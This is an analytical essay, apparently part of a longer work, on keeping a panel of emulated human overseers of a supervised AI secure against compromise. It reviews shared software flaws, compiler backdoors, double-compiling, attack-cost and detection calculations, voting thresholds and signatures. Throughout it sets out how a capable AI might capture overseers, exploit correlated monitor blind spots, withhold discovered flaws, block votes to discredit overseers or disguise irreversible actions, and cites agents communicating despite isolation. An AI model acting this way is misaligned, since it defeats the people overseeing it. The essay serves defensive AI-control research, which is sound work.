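Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart the machine or replace its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. AMI writes the controller software for many server makers. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this software that let an outsider take control without a password, and confirmed it in servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. By June the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as actively exploited. Running a different operating system on each server would not have helped, since the controller can replace the operating system. Operators could disconnect the controllers from every network, but then someone would have to visit the machines to repair them.

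A shared update channel can spread a fault faster than anyone can react. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its monitoring software. The update was available for 78 minutes, and by Microsoft's estimate it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers came from many manufacturers and belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, but they all ran Windows and the same monitoring program. Macs and Linux machines kept working. The failure was an accident, but an intruder in control of such a channel could alter as many machines just as quickly. Updating one overseer at a time would limit the damage from a fault that appears immediately, but it would not stop a hidden change that stays inactive until all four have installed it.

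Most versions of Linux include xz, a compression library. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, then added a backdoor in early 2024. It reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and openSUSE, which separate organisations produce. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. Most of the stable versions that companies use had not yet adopted the affected release of xz.

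Machines with no parts in common can still share an administrator or a power supply. An administrator with passwords for all four overseers could alter all four, and so could an intruder who stole those passwords. A power cut to all four is less worrying, provided that the AI has to stop when its overseers do.

### Flaws shared by operating systems

Individual incidents do not show how often different products have the same flaw. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues counted flaws shared between operating systems in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They extended the count in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), a paper that covers eleven server operating systems from 1994 to 2011. They selected 2,563 entries on these systems from more than 44,000, read them by hand, and discarded the vague, disputed and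 duplicate ones, which left 2,270.

About 43 per cent of these flaws were in applications that a dedicated server doesn't need, such as games and media players. The most relevant count for overseers leaves out those flaws and any that an attacker could not exploit over a network. The table gives that count for six pairs of systems.

| Pair | Flaws in each | Flaws in both | Shared flaws as a percentage of the smaller total |
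|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 183 and 138 | 85 | 62 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 and 90 | 33 | 53 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 28 and 69 | 13 | 46 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 108 and 69 | 6 | 9 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 62 and 138 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 62 and 28 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems that descend from the same code share many flaws, even if different organisations now maintain them. For example, OpenBSD and FreeBSD have a common ancestor, and Debian and Red Hat are both versions of Linux. Systems from different families share far fewer flaws, and about a third of the 55 possible pairs shared none of these flaws.

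Seven flaws each affected at least four operating systems, and one of them affected six. That flaw and two others of the seven were in the software that handles TCP, a basic internet protocol. Garcia and colleagues describe this software as probably the part that operating systems share most. All three flaws could make a machine stop responding but could not give an attacker control of it. Another of the seven affected five systems and let attackers redirect internet traffic by giving false answers to requests for addresses.

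To test whether past records help in choosing a good combination of systems, Garcia and colleagues selected them using earlier flaws, then counted the flaws reported between 2006 and 2010. Four identical Debian machines would have faced nine flaws, each present on all four. The best mixed group (Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD) had only one shared flaw, which affected two of the four. That is a large improvement, but the shared flaw could still have defeated a group designed to withstand only one compromised member.

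The later study used records from 2000 to 2009 to choose a group of operating systems and tested it on the following two years. It compared three ways of choosing the group: a simple count of shared flaws, a count that gives recent flaws more weight, and the time between reports of shared flaws. All three produced similar groups, usually with one system from each family. The simple count selected NetBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003, which had no network-exploitable flaws in common during the test period.

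However, those four systems had 46 such flaws in total: two each in NetBSD and Debian, six in Solaris and 36 in Windows. An intruder who knew of one suitable flaw in each of two systems would not have needed a flaw common to both. Garcia and colleagues expect finding two separate flaws to take longer, and hope that the operators will repair the first before the intruder finds the second.

Counting reported flaws has other limits:

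- The database does not show whether anyone can actually exploit a flaw, or whether the person who reported it checked every system listed.
- Researchers examine popular systems more closely, so a rare system may look safe because few people have looked.
- An entry may name a shared component without naming the operating systems that contain it, which would hide an overlap.

Garcia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,356 vulnerability notes published between 2000 and 2010 by US-CERT, the US computer emergency response team. About 21 per cent of the vulnerabilities affected more than one vendor. That figure covers all kinds of products, so it doesn't contradict the low overlap between well-chosen operating systems, but it suggests that the other software on the machines may share vulnerabilities.

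Different versions of one operating system may also offer some variety. Among seven releases of Debian and ten of Red Hat, 85 per cent of pairs shared no recorded flaw. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because the database sometimes omits obsolete versions that are also vulnerable, and old versions may not work with new hardware.

The best groups of operating systems in these studies are of limited use for running emulations today, because Nvidia supplies the software needed to compute on its data-centre chips for Linux and Windows but not for OpenBSD, NetBSD or Solaris. Operators could still use these groups on the small servers that decide which case file the overseers judge, since those servers need no AI chips. Protecting these servers matters because an intruder who captured enough of them could send different files to different overseers.

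### Tampering that leaves no trace in the source code

A compiler translates a program's source code into the instructions that a processor runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor that nobody would find by reading source code.

His argument starts from the fact that compilers are often written in the language they translate, so an older version compiles each new one. He gives a harmless example of how information can pass from one version to the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for a character. The programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the source code and compiles it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number with the symbol itself. Every later version still translates the symbol to 11, even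 though the number no longer appears anywhere in the source code.

A backdoor can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it. He could then restore the original source code, and anyone who compiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

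Thompson concludes in the lecture that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He adds that the same attack could work through any program that handles other programs, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's built-in instructions.

Wheeler reports that Thompson's altered compiler really existed, though it was never released to outsiders. Its users noticed that it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the hidden code. A more careful attacker would avoid that mistake. In 2015, criminals used a simpler form of the attack when they persuaded app developers to install a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat. The developers had written their apps separately, and reading the apps' source code would not have revealed the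 problem.

A shared compiler could likewise insert the same backdoor into four brain simulators written by four separate teams. The compilers for Nvidia, AMD and Intel AI chips are all based on LLVM, as the table of sources shows.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler developed a way to detect this attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had outlined in a few sentences. He calls it diverse double-compiling. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, it has three steps:

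1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin. This produces a new compiler that should behave exactly as the source code specifies, though its file will look different because another program translated it.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the resulting file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, both files are translations of the same source code by programs that behave identically, so they should match exactly. If it contains hidden code, the files will differ, unless the second compiler has inserted the same hidden code.

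Wheeler proved that double-compiling works when its assumptions hold and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. One was a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which double-compiling exposed. It correctly translated a program for calculating factorials, so it would have passed an ordinary test, but it altered a login program.

The method works only if the second compiler understands the language of the source code and the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler may contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. The machines that run the test and compare the files must also be trustworthy. Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code to check that it is harmless.

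The experiments in which separate programmers made the same mistakes are a weaker objection to double-compiling than to voting. Voting relies on separately written programs for every possible input, whereas double-compiling uses a single input, the compiler's source code. Two uncorrupted compilers are extremely unlikely to insert the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. An attacker could corrupt both on purpose, but would have to guess in advance which second compiler the defenders would use. The defenders can choose one after the attack, write their own or keep their choice secret.

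In practice, the second compiler may not be very different from the first. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, got identical results on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of his method by others, but says it adds only limited confidence because the three test systems shared much of their software.

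Chips are harder to check than software. Manufacturers often aren't allowed to see the full design of the circuits they make, because other companies own parts of it, and there is no cheap way to test whether two chips are identical. Researchers reported in 2019 that a form of X-ray imaging could map a chip without damaging it, which might eventually make such a comparison possible.

The most useful second compiler for overseers might be an old one. Operators could check LLVM with a compiler they archived before any AI could have tampered with it, running it on a computer of the same age. It would not matter if the check took weeks.

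### When an AI writes the software

An AI that writes programs is similar to a compiler because it turns a human description into working code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes giving Claude Code a 926-word specification for a coding agent, a program that writes software on request. The agent it produced then wrote another working agent from the same specification.

Monperrus himself draws the parallel with the 1984 lecture. If someone tampered with the AI model, the service that runs it or the computer it works on, the effects could pass unnoticed into every program the model generates. He recommends fixing the version of the model, recording everything it does and having people review the specification. The records would help investigators afterwards, but code generated from a harmless specification could still be harmful. Double-compiling does not solve the problem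 either, because two AI models given the same specification will write different programs, so an exact comparison would fail whether or not either model had been tampered with.

Four teams that build separate simulators with the same AI model share a dependency. Using four different models would be safer, though models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

### What only emulations share

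Any group of computers can have the weaknesses described so far. Emulated overseers would also depend on the process that turned people into programs, and that process is likely to come from even fewer sources than the hardware.

The 2026 memo that estimated the running cost of an emulation compares two methods of scanning a human brain. Electron microscopy at its present speed would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy uses a gel to swell the tissue 16 to 24 times so that ordinary optical microscopes can see the synapses. With faster optics than it uses now, it might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. At those prices, everyone would probably choose expansion microscopy, and any distortion it introduced could appear in every overseer. Operators could not check a scan by repeating it with the other method, because both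 methods destroy the brain.

After scanning, software has to trace the neurons. Experts who corrected the traces in a cubic millimetre of human tissue spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, so AI would have to do nearly all the work. A thousand people working 2,000 hours a year could check only about seven in every million neurons each year. Their checks could reveal a high rate of random errors but would almost certainly miss deliberate changes to a few thousand neurons.

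Different teams could trace the same images with separately developed software and compare the results. To do this they would have to keep the images, which would take up about a billion terabytes, hundreds of thousands of times as much as the finished wiring diagram. If the operators deleted the images to save money, nobody could recheck the tracing.

The neuron model is probably the most serious shared dependency. According to the memo, researchers will probably work out the rules by which neurons change roughly once, for the whole field, because most differences between people lie in their wiring. If researchers derive the rules by simulating molecules, they could adapt them to a new person by running that person's genes through the same software. Four overseers could then have different personalities, come from different scans and run on different chips, yet all contain the same mistake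 about how people learn.

A second, separate set of rules may be better value than more overseers. According to the memo, a million measurements on laboratory-grown neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the work requires. Running four overseers costs about $1.4 billion a year, so a second set of measurements would cost as much as running them for between one month and seven years. Two teams could still make the same mistakes, especially if they relied on the same earlier research, and if their models behaved differently, the operators might not know which to trust. Under the four-source rule, withstanding a bad neuron model would take four separate sets of rules.

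Tampering with the neuron model would resemble the attack on the compiler. Examining a person's scan, like examining clean source code, would reveal nothing wrong, because the alteration would be in the program that runs the scan. Reviewers might not be able to find it there either. If the learning rules are millions of fitted numbers instead of a few equations, nobody can check them by reading them.

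The danger is greater if the AI that the overseers judge, or an earlier model from the same company, helped build the neuron model. Nobody has yet built a working model of human learning, so operators cannot archive a version from before any AI could have tampered with it, as they can with a compiler.

The project's developers could keep the supervised AI and closely related systems out of the project, and use unrelated AI systems to check each step. They could also record volunteers' decisions on thousands of cases before scanning them, then give the same cases to the emulations. Comparing the decisions might reveal a general change in judgment, but probably not one that only a secret phrase triggers.

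## Whether a capable AI could compromise every copy

Engineers developed their models of shared failure to predict accidents. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini extended them to deliberate attacks. They argue that probability applies even to an attacker who knows what he is doing, though security specialists had often objected that it doesn't. In their view, the attacker doesn't know everything about the system, and the owner doesn't know when the next new kind of intrusion will succeed, so both have to reason under uncertainty. They accept that the probabilities are often only degrees of belief, and that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. An AI's attack on its overseers would be at least as hard to predict.

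Time is a poor measure of how well a computer resists attack, because a computer that nobody attacks can stay secure indefinitely. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead. Effort includes money, elapsed time, skill, and any practice on similar machines elsewhere. This measure also covers attacks that take no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. When somebody plants a backdoor before a system starts work, nearly all the effort goes into planting it, and using it later takes almost none. An AI that had tampered with the neuron model during the model's development would likewise need little effort to exploit the tampering later.

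How much effort redundancy adds depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. Wrecking all 13 sites, or guessing a separate password for each, would take nearly 13 times as much effort as attacking one site the same way. But an intruder who got into one server through a defect in software that they all ran could enter the other 12 with almost no extra effort. Redundancy could even make the system less secure if damage to one server could spread to the rest, because the intruder would then only have to get into the weakest.

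### Adding up the cost

Suppose an intruder has to capture k overseers to get a harmful action approved. If the machines share no flaws, and capturing them costs c₁, c₂ and so on from the easiest to the hardest, the cheapest attack costs

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

For example, suppose the four machines in a group would take 10, 20, 30 and 40 weeks of expert work to capture. If an action needs three approvals, the intruder captures the three easiest machines, which takes 60 weeks. Making the hardest machine ten times harder to capture would not change this total, so operators should strengthen the weaker machines first.

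The effort needed to attack different systems adds up but doesn't multiply. In a 2003 exchange on the security mailing list Bugtraq, participants estimated that defeating two different systems takes about twice the effort of defeating one, or somewhat less because the attacker can exploit what their designs have in common. Deploying two systems also costs the defender about twice as much.

If a single flaw that costs s to find would give access to every machine, the intruder pays whichever is less:

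min(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k, s)

If a shared flaw takes 25 weeks to find, an intruder can capture the whole group in less time than it would take to capture the two weakest machines separately. A flaw that worked on only the two strongest machines and took 15 weeks to find would also reduce the total to 25 weeks, because the intruder could capture the weakest machine in another 10.

### Attackers with limited resources

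Redundancy works better against an attacker who lacks the resources to guarantee success. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller with three communication channels and two-out-of-three voting. To forge a command, an attacker has to find the encryption keys of two channels by guessing. An attacker whose total number of guesses is a fraction τ of the possible keys for one channel can find that channel's key with probability τ, but two keys with probability of only about τ²/2. The best strategy is to find one channel's key before starting on the next, since every failed guess leaves fewer keys to try on that channel. For k keys, the probability is about τᵏ/k!, as long as τ is no more than 1.

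The table applies this formula to an intruder with a tenth of the effort needed to guarantee one capture. The last column gives the probability that every break-in goes unnoticed if operators have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one.

| Overseers to capture | Effort that guarantees success, compared with one | Chance of success with a tenth of the effort for one | Chance that nobody notices |
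|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 5 | Less than 0.0000001 | 0.17 |

The advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker gets stronger. In the same model, an attacker with just enough effort to guarantee one capture would make three captures 17 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent with twice that effort. Gashi and colleagues conclude that separate keys greatly strengthen protection that is already fairly strong, but add very little if it is weak. Searching for software flaws is less regular than trying keys, so the exact figures don't apply to overseers, but the pattern probably does.

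Gashi and colleagues also consider products that already contain a fatal flaw when the operators buy them. If five versions of a component are on the market and two are flawed, buying one version for all three channels gives a 40 per cent chance that every channel is flawed. Buying three different versions reduces the chance of a flawed majority to 30 per cent. But an attacker who only wants to steal information needs just one flawed channel, and the chance of that rises from 40 to 90 per cent.

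The information worth stealing from an overseer is the emulation itself. If every replica is a copy of one person, theft from any machine exposes them all. Using different people limits the theft to one person's emulation, which offsets part of the extra risk of using different machines.

### Getting caught

Although the work of compromising several overseers only adds up, the chances of escaping notice multiply. If operators notice each break-in 30 per cent of the time, an intruder who needs three captures has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of going unnoticed. An AI with a great deal to lose from being caught might not take that risk. But detection must have consequences for the AI. If operators only restored the overseers and let the AI carry on, it would have an 88 per cent chance of completing an unnoticed attack within five tries.

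The calculation also assumes that detection on one machine is independent of detection on the others. A monitor that catches 30 per cent of break-ins may catch every use of some techniques and miss the rest. An intruder who repeated one technique on three machines would then go unnoticed 70 per cent of the time, and one who knew which techniques the monitor missed would never be caught.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring intrusion detectors separately for each type of attack. Their equation for two detectors has the same form as the one for two overseers. The chance that both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across attacks. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and each detector misses 10 per cent of one type and 90 per cent of the other. If the detectors are weak against different types, 9 per cent of attacks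 get past both. If they are weak against the same type, 41 per cent get past both on average, and an attacker who uses only that type succeeds 81 per cent of the time. Each detector's average miss rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so operators cannot use it to choose between the pairs.

### Time limits and many agents

Regular restarts limit the intruder's time, because it has to control all k overseers at once. Suppose k is three, each capture takes an AI agent 300 hours, and every overseer restarts every four hours. A single agent would lose its first overseer long before it captured a second. But 1,200 agents in three teams could do the same 900 agent-hours of work in 45 minutes, if the work divided perfectly. Groups of this size already exist. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked out how to communicate with one another,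 though they were supposed to be isolated.

Restarts do little against attacks that an intruder has prepared in advance. Operators could make such attacks less useful by changing the machines a little at every restart. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposals to compile each copy of a program differently at random, so that an attack designed for one copy fails on another. Operators could then no longer compare the program files on two machines directly, but they could still compare the emulations' states if the arithmetic stayed the same.

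### What AI had done by December 2026

Finding software flaws became much easier during 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. By then, more than 33,000 of the total had been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

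Another unreleased Anthropic model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and turned them into working attacks in laboratory tests. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, the model gained full administrator rights on Linux but could only crash Windows. Anthropic reported the flaws to the manufacturers before publishing, and fixes are available. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether separately developed software would stop a capable AI. Windows and Linux come from different operating system families and share few recorded flaws, but one model found a separate way to attack each.

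Newer models are also much better at this work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests in which models received the source code of programs containing 21 known logic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the improvement, since the latest models could recall many of the older errors without seeing the code. On nine errors that no model recognised, the three models found zero, one and five respectively.

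The same research uncovered new flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, a part of Linux that checks programs before running them, and Caliptra. Caliptra is a "root of trust", the part of a chip that checks that firmware is genuine before the chip runs it. The flaw in Caliptra could have let unchecked firmware run. Restarting an overseer from a clean copy depends on this kind of component, so a flaw in it could let an intruder survive every restart.

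In October, emergency repairs to the programming language PHP showed how many systems a flaw in one shared component can endanger. About 70 per cent of websites use PHP. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model, though a person decided where to look. The details leaked two days before the planned repair, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaws within hours of the repair's release. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that more than a third of PHP websites ran versions that at first had no official repair.

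Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The flaws were harder to exploit on working websites than in demonstrations. An AI that finds a flaw may therefore still fail to take over the machine, although an AI that plans its own attack could put far more work into one valuable target than people scanning the internet put into each website.

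### Signed verdicts

Overseers prove their approval with digital signatures, so the machine that carries out an action is only as secure as the mathematics behind those signatures. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics rather than in any one program. Four overseers running signature programs by four different authors could therefore all be vulnerable if they all used an affected scheme.

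OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but the US National Security Agency had called the recent discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

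Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet in use. Overseers could sign every verdict with two schemes based on unrelated mathematics, and the machine could reject any verdict without both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The second signature would add very little computation, because signing takes far less than running an emulation.

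Changing cryptographic schemes protects later verdicts completely, since a signature only has to hold until the machine acts. But an intruder who copied an encrypted overseer years ago could still read it as soon as its original encryption failed.

### When every check needs the same ability

The attack-cost model is much less reassuring if the attacker improves faster than the defenders can add machines. In the example, capturing three overseers took 60 weeks. An AI ten times as efficient would need six, which is less than the weakest overseer alone took before. To get back to 60 weeks by adding machines of average difficulty, operators would have to make the AI capture about 30 overseers instead of three, and there are far fewer than 30 unrelated kinds of chip or operating system to buy. Detection would probably get worse too. If the chance of noticing each break-in fell from 30 to 3 per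 cent, all three break-ins would go unnoticed 91 per cent of the time.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind about political institutions. If a central bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. One check can fail without the others because legislators understand enough about the economy to use those that remain. Rost argues that if the institution were a superintelligent AI, its overseers could not follow its explanations, judge its answers or tell when it should be replaced. All three checks would then fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI does.

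Rost considers a single AI with legal authority and assumes it is at least trying to do its job, so the problem he describes doesn't require tampering. If the AI's plans became too complicated for any human mind to assess, different people, briefings and machines would no longer be separate protections for a panel of emulations. Running an emulation five times faster would give it more time to think, but it might still be unable to understand the plan.

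Rost gives no measurements to support the argument, and part of it is true by definition, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it undermines checks that work for ordinary institutions. He answers a related objection, that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superintelligent ruler, by showing that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. But his answer doesn't establish how large a gap must be to count as radical, or whether any AI has reached it.

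Some checks also require very little understanding. A simple machine can count signatures, compare two fingerprints or cut off the power without following the AI's reasoning. The most useful defenses against a far more capable AI are therefore those that depend least on anyone's judgment. Rost himself suggests that several AIs with different goals might check one another, and he considers the danger of relying on one system a problem that better design could solve.

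### Refusing when overseers disagree

One defense is to refuse any action on which the overseers disagree. An intruder who has captured only some of them then can't get an action approved unless the rest also approve it. This rule doesn't help if the AI deceives or persuades them all.

If an action needs k approvals from n overseers, an intruder has to capture k overseers to force it through but only n − k + 1 to block it. Requiring one more approval therefore means the intruder needs one more capture to force an action and one fewer to block it. The table uses the same capture times as before and adds a fifth machine that takes 50 weeks to capture.

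| Approvals needed | Weeks to force an action through | Weeks to block everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 of 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 of 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 of 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 of 5 | 60 | 60 |

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same trade-off for any decision by vote among parties that an attacker may have compromised. An AI might block its own proposals to make the overseers look useless, in the hope that the operators would replace them. Setting off alarms would be an easier way to do this. If any sign of a break-in suspends all work, an intruder can stop the work by breaking into one machine and being detected. During the PHP emergency, London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice.

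Refusal is also dangerous when the overseers vote on repairs. If security updates needed their approval, an intruder who blocked the vote could leave vulnerabilities unpatched. Operators should still be able to repair the system and switch off the AI without the overseers' approval.

### A small core with proofs

The overseers have to share some parts, including the program that counts signatures and the one that restarts them. Operators could keep these programs short and prove mathematically that they behave as specified. Such proofs take much less work with AI. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove safety properties of 123 open-source libraries, covering 239 of the points where other programs call them. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, quotes Anthropic as saying the work found bugs that had gone undetected "for years, despite trillions of test runs".

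The proofs apply to the compiled instructions rather than the source code, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, so the code under examination would include any backdoor a compiler had inserted. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. Operators could accept a proof from an AI they distrusted, as long as people wrote the specification or at least read it carefully.

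The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. The work covered programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated Linux system with one type of processor. A proof about a vote counter would not cover a flaw in the chip that runs it or a broken signature scheme. Operators also could not prove that a brain simulator is faithful to a person, because nobody can yet write down the conditions it would have to meet. They would also have to avoid changing the core, since any new feature would need a new proof.

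### Replacing parts at different times

If all four overseers rely on the same component, operators can limit the risk of an update by installing it on only two machines. Suppose the update repairs a known flaw but may contain a hidden one. Installing it on all four machines would expose them all to any hidden flaw, while waiting would leave them all exposed to the known one. If only two are updated, an intruder who exploits one of the flaws can compromise only two overseers. With three approvals required, the intruder would still need one of the other two to approve a harmful action by mistake, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time if each wrongly approved 1 per cent of such actions.

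The split leaves two machines running software with a published flaw. The intruder could use those two to block every action, or capture all four by exploiting both flaws. The split is therefore useful for a few days or weeks while people examine the update, but it should not be permanent.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser this way, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Repairs to open-source software were much slower. By late May, developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, reporting and repairing flaws as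 the new limit on progress.

Repairing most of the flaws doesn't help much, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw in each machine. Suppose an AI knows 20 usable flaws in each of three different machines, and the defenders independently find and repair 90 per cent of them. The AI still has an 88 per cent chance of keeping at least one flaw in any one machine, and a 68 per cent chance of keeping one in all three. If the defenders repair 99 per cent, those figures fall to 18 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Using different machines rather than identical ones then cuts the AI's chance of success by a factor of 30, compared with about 1.3 when the defenders repair 90 per cent. Gashi's results for encryption keys also suggest that diversity and repair work best together.

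The operators of a small group could reach a high repair rate sooner than the public can, because they could remove features they don't need and repair open-source code themselves. They would have to maintain their own versions of everything they changed, and they would hold a list of unrepaired flaws that an intruder could use. If the AI searching for flaws is the supervised AI or a closely related model, it could also report most flaws and withhold a few. Using an unrelated model would make this less likely, though it and the supervised AI may overlook some of the same flaws.

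### Keeping people in the vote

Operators could reserve one or more of the required approvals for living people. An intruder can't edit a person's memory through a network connection, and a flaw in the brain simulator would not affect people. The extra wages would be trivial. Four to five people working ordinary hours could keep up with one emulation running around the clock at natural speed, and would cost $200 an hour instead of $40,000.

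The main drawback of human review is delay. If emulations ran at five times natural speed, they could finish a week's study of a case in less than a day and a half, but would then have to wait for the human reviewer. Operators could ask for human approval only for irreversible actions, but then someone would have to decide which actions are irreversible, and the AI would have a reason to disguise those actions as reversible.

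Living reviewers can also be compromised. Littlewood and colleagues counted bribery and blackmail as attacks on a computer system in 1993, and a person can fall for the same persuasive argument as an emulation. An intruder could also attack the screens on which living reviewers read the evidence or the electronic devices they use to send their approvals. Printed case files and a signing device that displays the action in full would make this harder. If Rost is right about radical gaps in ability, a living reviewer would understand the AI's plan no better than the emulations do, but could still be the only panel member whose mind the AI had no way to rewrite.
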